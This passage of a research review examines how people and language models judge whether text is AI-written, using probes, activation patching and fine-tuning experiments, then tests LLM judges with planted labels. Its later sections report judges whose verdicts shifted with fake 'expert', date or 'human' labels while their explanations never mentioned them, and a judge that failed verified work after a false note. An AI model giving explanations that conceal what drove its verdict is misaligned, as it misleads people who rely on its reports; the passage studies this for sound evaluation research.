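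Jakesch and colleagues then used the pattern to fool new participants. They generated many profiles and kept those that a program trained on the earlier judgements predicted people would call human. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. This confirms that the features together predict how people will judge new texts, but it doesn't show which feature affected their judgements, because the researchers selected whole texts instead of changing one feature at a time.

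More recent studies suggest that these habits persist. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), participants often took emotion in health advice as a sign that a person had written it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites accuracies of 46.6% for readers of poetry and about 55% for people trained to spot GPT-3 text.

### Readers who know AI prose well

People who often use language models for writing are much better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four rarely used language models, or never used them for writing. On the first 60 articles, they flagged 57% of the AI texts and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. The five who often wrote or edited with language models flagged 93% of the AI texts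 and 4% of the human ones. These five went on to judge 300 articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or disguised, and their majority vote was wrong only once.

The inexperienced readers treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, much as Laubrock's models treated long words. The experienced readers looked for particular words that the chatbots of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed formulaic sentences, and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. One watched for names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles did include someone named Emily or Sarah.

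Even these readers could be misled when the AI changed. One caught 87 to 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, and none of the disguised ones. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of human writing, and o1-pro used both often. Another reader relied mainly on words that OpenAI's models overuse. When the AI articles came from Claude, this reader missed a fifth of them and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI.

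Five people are a small sample, and the clues are the ones they reported, which may differ from the ones they used. But after the first person did well, Russell and colleagues chose the other four for their background, and all four also did well, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

### When a valid cue reverses

Laubrock's formality scores pointed towards AI in the textbook summaries and towards humans in the other two collections. Other cues reverse too. Laubrock trained two more classifiers to separate AI from human news articles, one using words and word pairs and the other using short strings of letters. When applied unchanged to the chat messages, both tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones (d' = −.53 and −.55). The classifiers had learned only what distinguished AI from human news articles, and many of those differences were reversed in the chat messages.

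A sensitivity below zero on the chats therefore doesn't prove that the cues a model uses are misleading for AI writing in general. The same cues might work for articles and mislead only on group chats.

A cue's usefulness can also depend on the question. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, first-person pronouns did not predict whether a profile was machine-written. Among the 1,600 hotel reviews that Laubrock analysed, they were the best single predictor of whether a human reviewer was lying (r = −.33 with being genuine), but the post-trained models did not use them. Those models instead tended to judge long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail barely predicted whether a review was genuine (r = .03).

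### Is the stereotype of AI prose out of date?

Laubrock suggests that the models may have absorbed an outdated stereotype. Many texts about AI describe the formal, elaborate and impersonal writing of early chatbots, but a current model imitating a group chat no longer writes that way. If this explanation is right, the error will change with every generation of models. A rival explanation is that models find their own style familiar and call it human. They would then judge formal assistant prose to be human, but they did the opposite with the chats.

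The stereotype may describe AI systems quite well at any date when they write as assistants, and fail when they write as somebody else, so "outdated" may be the wrong word for it. ChatGPT 5.3 is a recent model, and its textbook summaries were still more formal than the human ones. Jakesch and colleagues found fewer long words in AI-written profiles than in human-written ones, even though the AI was GPT-2 or GPT-3, which predate ChatGPT. In those profiles and in Laubrock's chats, the AI was imitating ordinary people.

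Neither version explains the results for the textbook summaries. A judge who takes formal writing as a sign of AI should beat chance there, but Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 scored clearly below chance, and Qwen3 and Apertus scored at about chance. Either these models didn't apply the rule to summaries or other cues outweighed it. Laubrock's published cue analysis covers only the chats and the hotel reviews, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

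*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's idea of what AI writing looks like can become outdated. In the study, 15 models wrote 1,000 texts each, then judged all of those texts and 1,000 human ones. The published scores imply that DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, flagged about 80% of the texts by Llama 3.3, a model of the same year, and about 45% of the human texts. It flagged only about 27% of the texts by Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, so it mistook human writing for AI writing more often than it caught the newer model's.

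When the writing model was released doesn't fully explain the results, though, since DeepSeek-V3 flagged about 69% of the texts by Qwen3.6, which is also from 2026. The verdicts are also yes-or-no, which makes them weaker evidence of a reversal than graded ratings.

### Do larger and newer models still get it backwards?

Reversed judgements of authorship go back at least to 2024. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave AI models transcripts of Turing tests, in which an interrogator questions a witness who may be a person or a machine. According to Laubrock, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, identified the witnesses less accurately than chance.

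Laubrock's pilot test with commercial models, described earlier, suggests that larger models are better at ranking chat messages by how likely they are to be AI-written. GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest of the four, was the only one whose confidence ratings tended to rank human messages as more likely to be AI-written than AI messages. GPT-5.4 ranked the AI message higher in 53 to 73% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 63 to 76%. The larger models still seldom answered "AI", even about their own writing. GPT-5.4 gave that answer for at most 7% of its messages and Claude Opus 4.6 for at most 14%.

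The open models don't show the same trend. Gemma 3 12B, which has three times as many parameters as Gemma 3 4B, did better on the newspaper segments and the summaries. But on the chats, its judgments were still reversed and just as wrong as the smaller model's, and with its usual chat format its d' fell to −1.09.

The newest models can usually tell whether a longer text was written by an AI. In Yuan and colleagues' study, average accuracy was 52% for models from 2023 and early 2024, 60.5% for the next generation and 93.7% for models from 2026. The oldest models called nearly everything human. The middle group flagged more of the AI texts but also 36.5% of the human ones, while the newest flagged only 3.6% of the human ones. On texts by 2026 models, the error rates correspond to a d' (a measure of how well the models distinguish AI from human texts, whichever answer they favor) of about .2,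 .4 and 2.9, so the newest models have become much better at distinguishing the texts and not merely readier to answer "AI".

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested 72 models and found the same rise. Accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Across the 61 models with a general capability score, accuracy correlated with that score at .94. Size alone can't explain the improvement, because Qwen3.8 27B, an open model just over twice as large as Laubrock's largest, recognised 89.5% of the fully AI-written texts and 99.6% of the fully human ones.

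The newest models might do as well on short German chats, but neither study tested that, so the reversal there may remain. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words and were mostly in English, whereas Laubrock's messages were in German and about 25 words long. Desai and colleagues also prompted the models to list and weigh the evidence, while Laubrock's open models had to answer in one word.

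Better accuracy hasn't brought agreement about what the cues mean. Yuan and colleagues asked every model to explain its verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 cited the detail and coherence of a GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice as signs of a human author, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited the same text's predictable transitions and even tone as signs of AI. Mixtral, an early model, mentioned coherence in 83% of its explanations when it caught an AI text and in 86% when it missed one, so knowing that it mentioned coherence barely helps predict its verdict.

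A model's explanation may also cite a cue that played no part in its answer. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date earlier than the first language models as proof that a text was human. When it did this for texts with human ideas but prose written or edited by an AI, its verdict on the prose was right only 35% of the time, compared with 80% for such texts overall. Desai and colleagues tested whether dates affected the verdicts by changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. At most four verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt again. Many of the texts that combine human ideas with AI prose are human originals with light AI editing, which would look human and contain old dates anyway.

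## Why does a model follow invalid cues when it holds better information?

The German texts in Laubrock's authorship test contained valid cues, since a classifier trained on word frequencies could pick out the AI texts, yet several models ordered the chat messages the wrong way round. Either the models fail to register the valid cues, or they register but don't use them. Researchers can only infer which it is from the judgements when the judge is human, but with an open-weight model they can also record and even replace the internal states between the text and the answer.

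Laubrock therefore splits the judge's side of the lens into representation, which is what the model's internal states contain about the text, and readout, which is how the model turns those states into an answer.

In every layer, the model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. A token's state can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Laubrock's standard prompt consists of an instruction, the text, a question about the text's author and the German word for "answer". The model produces its verdict from the last token's state, so information about the text can reach the verdict only through the states of the tokens that follow the text.

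### Probes

A probe tests whether a language model's internal states contain a piece of information, without changing the model. The researcher runs the model on texts of known authorship and, for each text, saves the state at one layer and position as a list of numbers. A simple classifier then learns which weighted sum of those numbers best separates AI texts from human ones, and the researcher tests it on other texts.

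Laubrock's probes reached a median d' of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries two thirds of the way through the network. But four of the six post-trained models scored well below chance in their answers on the same chat messages. The probes' performance fell to chance when Laubrock shuffled the authorship labels, so they had not simply memorised the texts.

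The models' states contain features from which someone with the right labels could work out who wrote a message. The probe learned from such labels, which the models did not have, so its success doesn't mean that the models identify the writer and then give the opposite answer. The information is also fairly superficial, because a probe that used only the numbers representing the words, before the first layer had processed them, still reached 1.48 on the chats. Probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments tended to order the chats wrongly, with a median d' of −.46 in the Gemma models. These models therefore don't seem to have one internal signal for "written by an AI" that works for both kinds of text.

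### Which layers and positions carry the change?

After post-training, d' fell by an average of .34 (95% interval .11 to .56). The average fall was .29 when two more prompt wordings were included. Results for individual combinations of model and text collection were less stable, and only 8 of the 18 got worse under all three wordings.

Developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of post-training for three of the base models. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from +.43 to −.04 during supervised fine-tuning and stayed there through the later stages. OLMo 2 fell from −.12 to −.50 during supervised fine-tuning. Most of the other declines also happened at that stage, so the later stages are not the main cause.

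Model stitching can show which layers are responsible for a change that fine-tuning made in a model's judgments. The fine-tuned version has the same architecture as the base model and started from its weights, so a researcher can combine layers from the two. The prompt passes through the first few layers of one version, and the resulting states go into the remaining layers of the other. If the hybrid judges like the version that supplied the first few layers, the weights in those layers are enough to produce the difference.

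Apertus has 32 layers. A hybrid with the first eight from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned version scored +.59 on the summaries, slightly above the base model. The reverse combination scored −.50. The change from fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the early layers, not just on the last few, where the model selects a word.

The −.50 is also well below both original versions, so mixing layers can itself have an effect. Laubrock tested the hybrids on statements of fact, a task that fine-tuning had barely affected, and they stayed close to the originals. But the models were far from chance on those statements, and a small disturbance reorders cases more easily when a model is near chance. On the chats, early base layers undid the effect of fine-tuning, but early fine-tuned layers alone did not produce it.

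Activation patching narrows the change down to particular positions in the prompt. The researcher runs one version of the model on a prompt and saves its states at a chosen layer. The researcher then runs the other version on the same prompt, replaces its states at selected positions in that layer with the saved ones, and lets it continue to an answer. If it now judges like the first version, the replaced states carried the difference. The table shows d' on the textbook summaries after patching at layer 16, halfway through Apertus.

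| Version receiving the states | No swap | States of the text swapped | States after the text swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +.43 | +.43 | −.42 |
| Fine-tuned version | −.04 | −.11 | +.41 |

Swapping the states at the text made almost no difference, but swapping the states at the question and the answer cue transferred the whole difference or more. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. So from about the middle of the network onward, the two versions' representations of the text are interchangeable for this purpose, and the change is in the positions after the text. This is compatible with the stitching result because the early layers process the question as well as the text.

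The two models differ in the lower layers. Between layers 2 and 12 of Apertus, the states of the text carried between about a fifth and two thirds of the difference, depending on the layer and the direction of the swap. In OLMo 2, they carried none of it at any layer. By layer 16, the later positions already contain much of the information they use from the text, so patching at that depth locates the difference without identifying the computation that produced it.

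Probes gave similar results. A probe trained on the text positions of one version worked almost as well on the other, but at the last position its d' fell by between .7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. In four of the six families, new probes trained on the post-trained version also did worse at the last position than probes trained on the version before post-training, on at least one collection. In those families, post-training changed the readout and also reduced the information available at the position where the answer forms.

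Post-training also changed how strongly a statement in the prompt affects the answer. Laubrock told the models in one prompt that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in another that 80% did. The odds of an AI author rise 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models raised them by 6 to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models raised them by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of the increase occurs because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general.

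### Negated statements

On another task, post-training had the opposite effect. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In all six base models, probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. But the base models' answers had a d' of only .80 for OLMo 2 and −.88 for Apertus, which means that Apertus tended to rate the false statements as truer. After supervised fine-tuning, d' rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value possible with this set of statements.

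Another probe suggests what misled the base models. Laubrock trained it on statements without "not", and in both models it ranked false negated statements above true ones (d' = −1.28 and −1.43). It had evidently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which is an excellent cue to the truth of "Bokaro is in India" but points the wrong way for "Bokaro is not in India". The base models' answers may have followed the same association, although Laubrock didn't check this statement by statement.

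The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 did not need the repair because they already judged the negated statements perfectly. Post-training lowered OLMo 3's score to 3.80.

The repair also shows that post-training can change the representation, not only the readout. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's layer 12 states for the statement with those of the fine-tuned version transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same kind of swap transferred at most 23% at any layer, and most of the repair was in the positions after the statement.

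A difference in the training data may explain why the same training helped with negation and harmed authorship judgements. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A sample of Apertus's data gave a similar result. The search used fixed word patterns, so it could have missed requests phrased in other ways. It also cannot show which conversations caused the improvement on negation.

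### Changing the training data

Laubrock then tested the influence of training data directly. Every run started from the OLMo 2 base model and used the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Most runs added about 2,000 judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a German news text. These judgements were correct in one condition and random in another. In a third, the more formal texts were labelled "AI", whoever had written them. The table gives the resulting d'.

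| Texts judged | Conversations only | Correct answers | "Formal means AI" | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −.30 | 4.28 | .11 | .13 |
| Newspaper segments | −.06 | 2.18 | −.35 | −.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −.12 | 1.39 | .32 | .03 |
| Chat messages | .04 | −.58 | −.29 | −.21 |

Training on correct answers taught the model to recognise AI-written news and helped with the other two formal collections, including newspaper segments by a different AI from those in the training set. But accuracy on the chats fell below chance. The model had learned cues that were reversed for chats, even though every answer in its training set was right.

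The model still held the information about the chats, since probes reached 1.32 on them, but it seems to have applied the rules for news instead. Laubrock tested this by scoring each chat message with a probe trained on news in the original base model. These scores correlated at .68 with the answers of the correctly trained models and at only .04 with those of the models trained on random answers.

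The stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI had a smaller effect. Compared with random answers, it improved judgements of textbook summaries by .29 (interval .11 to .49), as expected, because the AI texts in that collection really are more formal. Its effects on judgements of the other two collections are too uncertain to interpret.

The experiment shows that a small set of examples can determine the direction of a judgement, but it doesn't explain the decline after the official fine-tuning. The official version of OLMo 2 scored about −.5 on the newspaper segments and the summaries, whereas the model trained on conversations alone stayed close to zero. Laubrock used only 2% of the official conversations and trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, and either difference could have affected the scores.

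All these models are small, and only two had suitable checkpoints for stitching and patching authorship judgements. The newest large models are much better at recognising longer AI texts, so their readout may differ. Laubrock cannot share the three German collections, so other researchers can rerun the work on negated statements but not the work on authorship.

### Comparing quantities

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found a similar gap without looking inside the models. They asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of items on ten quantities, such as the lengths of two rivers or the populations of two cities. They also asked separately for the value for each river, city or other item. If a model gives a greater length for the Nile than for the Danube, it has the information it needs to say which is longer.

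Ranking the items by the numbers the models gave was more accurate than having the models compare the items directly. The smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than guessing. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared items less accurately, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the differences between models. The scoring slightly favoured the numbers, because when a reply contained several, the researchers used the one closest to the truth.

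Lehmann and colleagues then examined three cues: order of mention, popularity (measured by page views), and word association. For example, a river's name may be closer to "longest" than to "shortest" in a table of word meanings computed from text.

Popularity is often a valid cue. The more popular of two countries had the larger population in 68% of pairs, although the more popular of two chemical elements had the higher atomic number in only 24%. To separate the effects of the cues from one another and from the effect of knowledge, the researchers selected a subset of pairs in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect.

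| What favours the right answer | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | up to almost 2 |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | about 1.5 in the largest models |

Qwen3-1.7B had the ratio of almost 2. For a model that is right half the time overall, a ratio of 2 would mean 67% correct when the larger item is in the favoured position and 33% when it is in the other. Order of mention is an invalid cue because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. It still influenced the answers of most small and medium-sized models more than their own numbers did.

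A formula using only the three cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than their own numbers did. The largest models relied on their numbers more selectively. Lehmann and colleagues compared choices where a model followed its numbers against the cues with choices where it followed the cues against its numbers. For 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two numbers was about .8 of a standard deviation larger when the model followed its numbers. For 1-billion-parameter models, it was only about .04 larger. Falling back on popularity when two estimates are close or vague is a reasonable policy in the real world, though it is useless on the balanced subset.

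### Recognising a source's record without using it

Zhang and colleagues' experiment on contradictory sources shows that much newer models can also identify a cue and ignore it. In the main part of the experiment, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight.

The table gives results for seven of the 13 models on 300 scenarios. The third column shows how far support moved towards an account, in percentage points, when its source received the better record. The last column shows the effect of mentioning an account first, so a negative value means the model favoured the account mentioned last.

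| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of being mentioned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −0.2 |

The confidence interval for Qwen3.8-27B's swap effect runs from 0.0 to 0.0. Changes in opposite directions would have widened the interval, so the swap evidently didn't change the model's choice in any scenario.

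Qwen3.5-27B comes closest to following an invalid cue in place of a valid one. The records had almost no effect on its judgments, but the order of the reports shifted them by 44 points, even though that order was independent of when the events had happened. Failure to recognise the better source doesn't explain why the records had so little effect. Swapping them changed the model's judgments by only 0.7 points even in scenarios where it identified that source correctly under both arrangements.

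A model can make little use of the records and still weigh other evidence well. GPT-5.4 largely disregarded the records, but its support moved by 70 points depending on whether two reports came from separate observations or the same one. When a trusted record settled the dispute, all seven models gave the right answer in at least 96% of cases.

A model may be able to compare the sources' records when asked which source is more reliable, but never do so when asked which account it supports, because only the first question directly calls for the comparison. Restating the facts closer to the decision increased the effect of the records in two Qwen models, which supports this explanation for those models.

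### A shared mechanism for hints

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced a related error to particular components of the network. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B." They counted an error only if the model answered the same question correctly without the hint, so each error was a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

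The components are attention heads, small units in each layer that carry information between positions in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of eight heads at the last position with what those heads had produced without the hint. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this restored the right answer in 69 to 92% of the cases where the hint had changed it. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%.

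The same eight heads also worked for three other kinds of hint: a false earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier copy of the question with a wrong solution. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the effect was spread over more heads.

This mechanism exists before post-training. When the researchers copied the base model's weights for the relevant heads into a post-trained model, that model followed hints about as often as before. Base models also follow hints when the prompt is plain text, and in that format post-training made four of six models less likely to follow them. Earlier comparisons suggested the opposite effect, partly because they used the chat format. Most of the base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change.

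Very little training was enough to make a model follow hints in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no hints. It then followed hints at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a program's check, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons between checkpoints.

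The researchers also swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after that final stage. For hints phrased as a user's opinion, the swap moved each checkpoint's behaviour 61 to 73% of the way to the other's. Like Laubrock's patching, this places the change well before the end of the network.

The study tested whether models follow a user's hint. It did not test judgements of authorship, lies or attraction, so its findings may not explain why a model takes long words for a sign of AI. Even for hints, patching the attention heads had much less effect when models answered in their own words instead of picking from multiple choices. It restored about 16% of the abandoned answers in one model and 7% in another, and in the second model, patching random heads restored nearly as many.

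### Human text, post-training or missing feedback?

Models could learn invalid cues from their pretraining text, which contains many human beliefs about how liars talk and how machines write. On the chats, Qwen3's base model, which has had no post-training, already weighted the 34 text properties against their validity, with a matching index of −.53.

In Laubrock's hotel reviews, half of the genuine reviews and half of the fakes are positive, so praise cannot help to tell them apart. Yet the base models judged positive reviews to be more truthful, and whether a review was positive accounted for 41 to 90% of the variation in their judgements. The models may simply have associated "truthful", a favourable word, with other favourable words, rather than formed a belief about liars. None of these studies traced a cue to particular training texts, so the explanation of where the stereotypes come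 from remains a plausible guess.

Post-training has no consistent effect on such errors. It introduced Gemma 3 12B's tendency to associate long words with AI and lowered the sensitivity of authorship judgements on average. But it also corrected judgements of negated statements, and in five of the six families it reduced the share of variation due to praise in the hotel reviews to between 2 and 32%. The explanation must therefore lie in what the post-training data contain. The 200 examples that brought out hint-following suggest that post-training can also activate a habit already formed in the first stage of training, in which case the first two explanations are compatible.

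A third explanation is that models seldom get feedback on whether such judgements are right. Laubrock's search fits this explanation, since the fine-tuning data contained thousands of true-or-false questions but apparently no authorship judgements. The training experiment fits it too, because correct answers helped. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt also raised d' on the chats in 8 of 11 model conditions. But with those examples, post-trained Gemma 3 4B rose only from −.72 to −.27, while its base model reached +.48.

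Missing feedback can explain why an error persists, but not why it points in a particular direction. A judge with no feedback and no prior leaning should perform at chance, not below it. Judges given feedback learn the cues that work in the cases it covers, as the reversed judgements of the chats show. Feedback also did not help the people who judged online profiles in the study by Jakesch and colleagues.

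The three explanations work best as parts of one process. The model learns associations in pretraining, some of them misleading, and post-training influences which of them affect its answers. Unless the training data include known outcomes from the setting being judged, neither stage favours the associations that are valid there. The link between particular training data and particular errors is the least certain part. Laubrock proposes testing it by repeating the fine-tuning with a larger share of the original conversations and removing selected parts, such as those in which the assistant talks about AI.

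## Do planted cues change a model's verdict, and does the model say so?

Most of the findings on speed dates, lies and chat messages are correlations. To find out whether a cue causes a verdict, researchers plant it. They change one feature of the material, keep the rest fixed and check whether the verdict changes.

### Counting changed verdicts

The simplest cue to plant is a label. A judge compares two answers to a question, the first labeled as written by an expert and the second as from an unknown source. The judge then compares the same answers in the same order with the labels swapped. If the verdict changes, the cause is either the labels or chance.

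The table gives an invented result for 100 pairs of answers.

| The judge prefers | Pairs | First answer wins when labelled "expert" | First answer wins when labelled "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer both times | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The second answer both times | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The "expert" answer both times | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| The "unknown" answer both times | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 45 |

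The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changed, here 25 + 5 = 30%. In the best-known experiments, the rate is defined this way but calculated as the difference between the two totals, 65 − 45 = 20 points. This net shift is the share of pairs in which the verdict moved with the expert label minus the share in which it moved against it. It shows the direction of the effect, and random changes tend to cancel out, but it can be much smaller than the share of verdicts that changed. In one real experiment with 100 pairs, the totals were 62 and 44, so the net shift was 18, but between 18 and 94 verdicts could have changed.

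The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the cue. The judge in the example explains 200 verdicts, so if ten explanations mention a label, the rate is 5%. The rate can be low without any concealment, because the labels made no difference in 70 of the pairs. But if the labels caused the 30 changes, one of the two verdicts in each of those pairs differs from the verdict without labels. A judge that mentioned the label whenever it affected a verdict would therefore mention it in at least 30 of the 200 explanations, or 15%. When only the net shift is available, half of it is a safe minimum for that judge's rate.

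### Expert or unknown, old or new

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this experiment on GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). The models compared 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories. The labels were all made up, and each was a single sentence such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field."

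The date had the largest effect on GPT-4o. It preferred the first Reddit answer in 72 pairs when the labels dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, and in 42 pairs when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 points. The shift was 16 points on the stories. Gemini shifted towards the newer text by 16 points on the answers and 4 on the stories. Both models also favoured texts labelled as human over texts labelled as AI-written, by 4 and 6 points on the answers and by 16 and 22 on the stories. GPT-4o favoured "expert" over "unknown" by 18 points and "human" over "unknown" by 7.

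The smallest of these shifts could be chance. A net shift of 4 would have a p-value of .125 even if only four verdicts changed, all in the same direction.

Neither model mentioned a label in any explanation. Both justified their verdicts by qualities such as clarity and completeness. If GPT-4o had reported the dates on Reddit answers whenever they affected its verdict, it would have mentioned them in at least 15% of its explanations for those answers.

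Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six models from 2024 or 2025 and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for the stories. Each cell gives the net shift in points, followed by the share of explanations that mention the label.

| Judge | Human over AI | New over old | Educated over uneducated |
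|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 / 0% | 9 / 1% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 / 1.5% | 31 / 0% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 / 0% | 29 / 5% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 / 0% | 71 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 / 0% | 14 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku is the most extreme case. Its verdicts on the stories followed the date so closely that at least 35% of its explanations should have mentioned it, but none did. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction.

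The shift averaged 23 points for the stories and 18 for the Reddit answers across all labels and models. Marioriyad and colleagues infer that judges lean more on labels when quality is a matter of taste. The story pairs may also have been closer in quality, since cues mostly change verdicts that were already close. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) showed this with eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of text. Across most of its tests, planted cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below .6, and only 3% of those above .9. A shift rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge, so studies that use different pairs are hard to compare.

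### Are judges released in 2026 less suggestible?

Lukassen and colleagues also tested five ordinary language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They sent every original prompt twice to measure how often a model changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same, and subtracted that rate from the rate of change after planting a cue. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when they added an irrelevant note to the prompt, but it also changed 9% when it received the same prompt again, so the corrected rate is only about 2 percentage points.

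Several familiar cues rarely change the newer judges' verdicts. Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o. A note saying that most people prefer the worse answer shifted between 1 and 9% of their verdicts towards that answer, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Attributing the worse answer to a famous model had little effect on most of the newer judges.

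Invented citations still have a large effect, but the direction has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it carried a fake reference. The 2026 judges chose such an answer less often, by 32 to 39 percentage points when it was the better answer. The same reference makes these judges look more accurate when it is attached to the worse answer, although they are still reacting to the reference. A bias can therefore look like good judgement in an experiment that plants a cue on only one side.

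None of these tests used the labels "expert", "human" and "AI", so they don't repeat the earlier experiment on newer models. The closest match is *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model first chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The judges then scored these selections from 1 to 7, with each selection labelled as the judge's own or another language model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores on average to selections labelled as their own. Without labels, and after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the models showed no general preference for their own work.

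Labels also affect models that search the web and choose for a user. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, first identified which websites each of 12 models favoured. They then took pairs of search results that met the same requirements and swapped the websites shown, leaving the text unchanged. The models chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a favoured site. The effect was 9 to 21 points for scholarly papers and 2 to 24 for hotels.

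A judge that can check the facts can still be swayed by a false cue. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a judge able to inspect a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly, yet gave the job a failing verdict after reading a false note from an "expert". The judge scored the job .70 with the note and .99 without it.

### Does confident wording sway a judge?

Wording that signals certainty is harder to plant than a label because it is part of the text. In early work from 2023, Zhou and colleagues showed that adding phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I've heard it's" to a question changed how often models answered correctly, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) recounts. The models in that experiment answered questions themselves rather than judging someone else's answers.

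Jhang's own experiment is closer to judging. Models estimated how likely a statement was, then received one more piece of information and estimated again. For example, if the ground is wet and people carry umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby should lower that estimate. The new information began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the "Someone said that" wording moved the estimate 2 to 9 percentage points less.

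Trusting hearsay less is reasonable, and Jhang makes no claim about how much less models should trust it. Lower trust should only make models change their estimates by less, but in seven of the set-ups the hearsay wording also made them more likely to move the estimate in the wrong direction.

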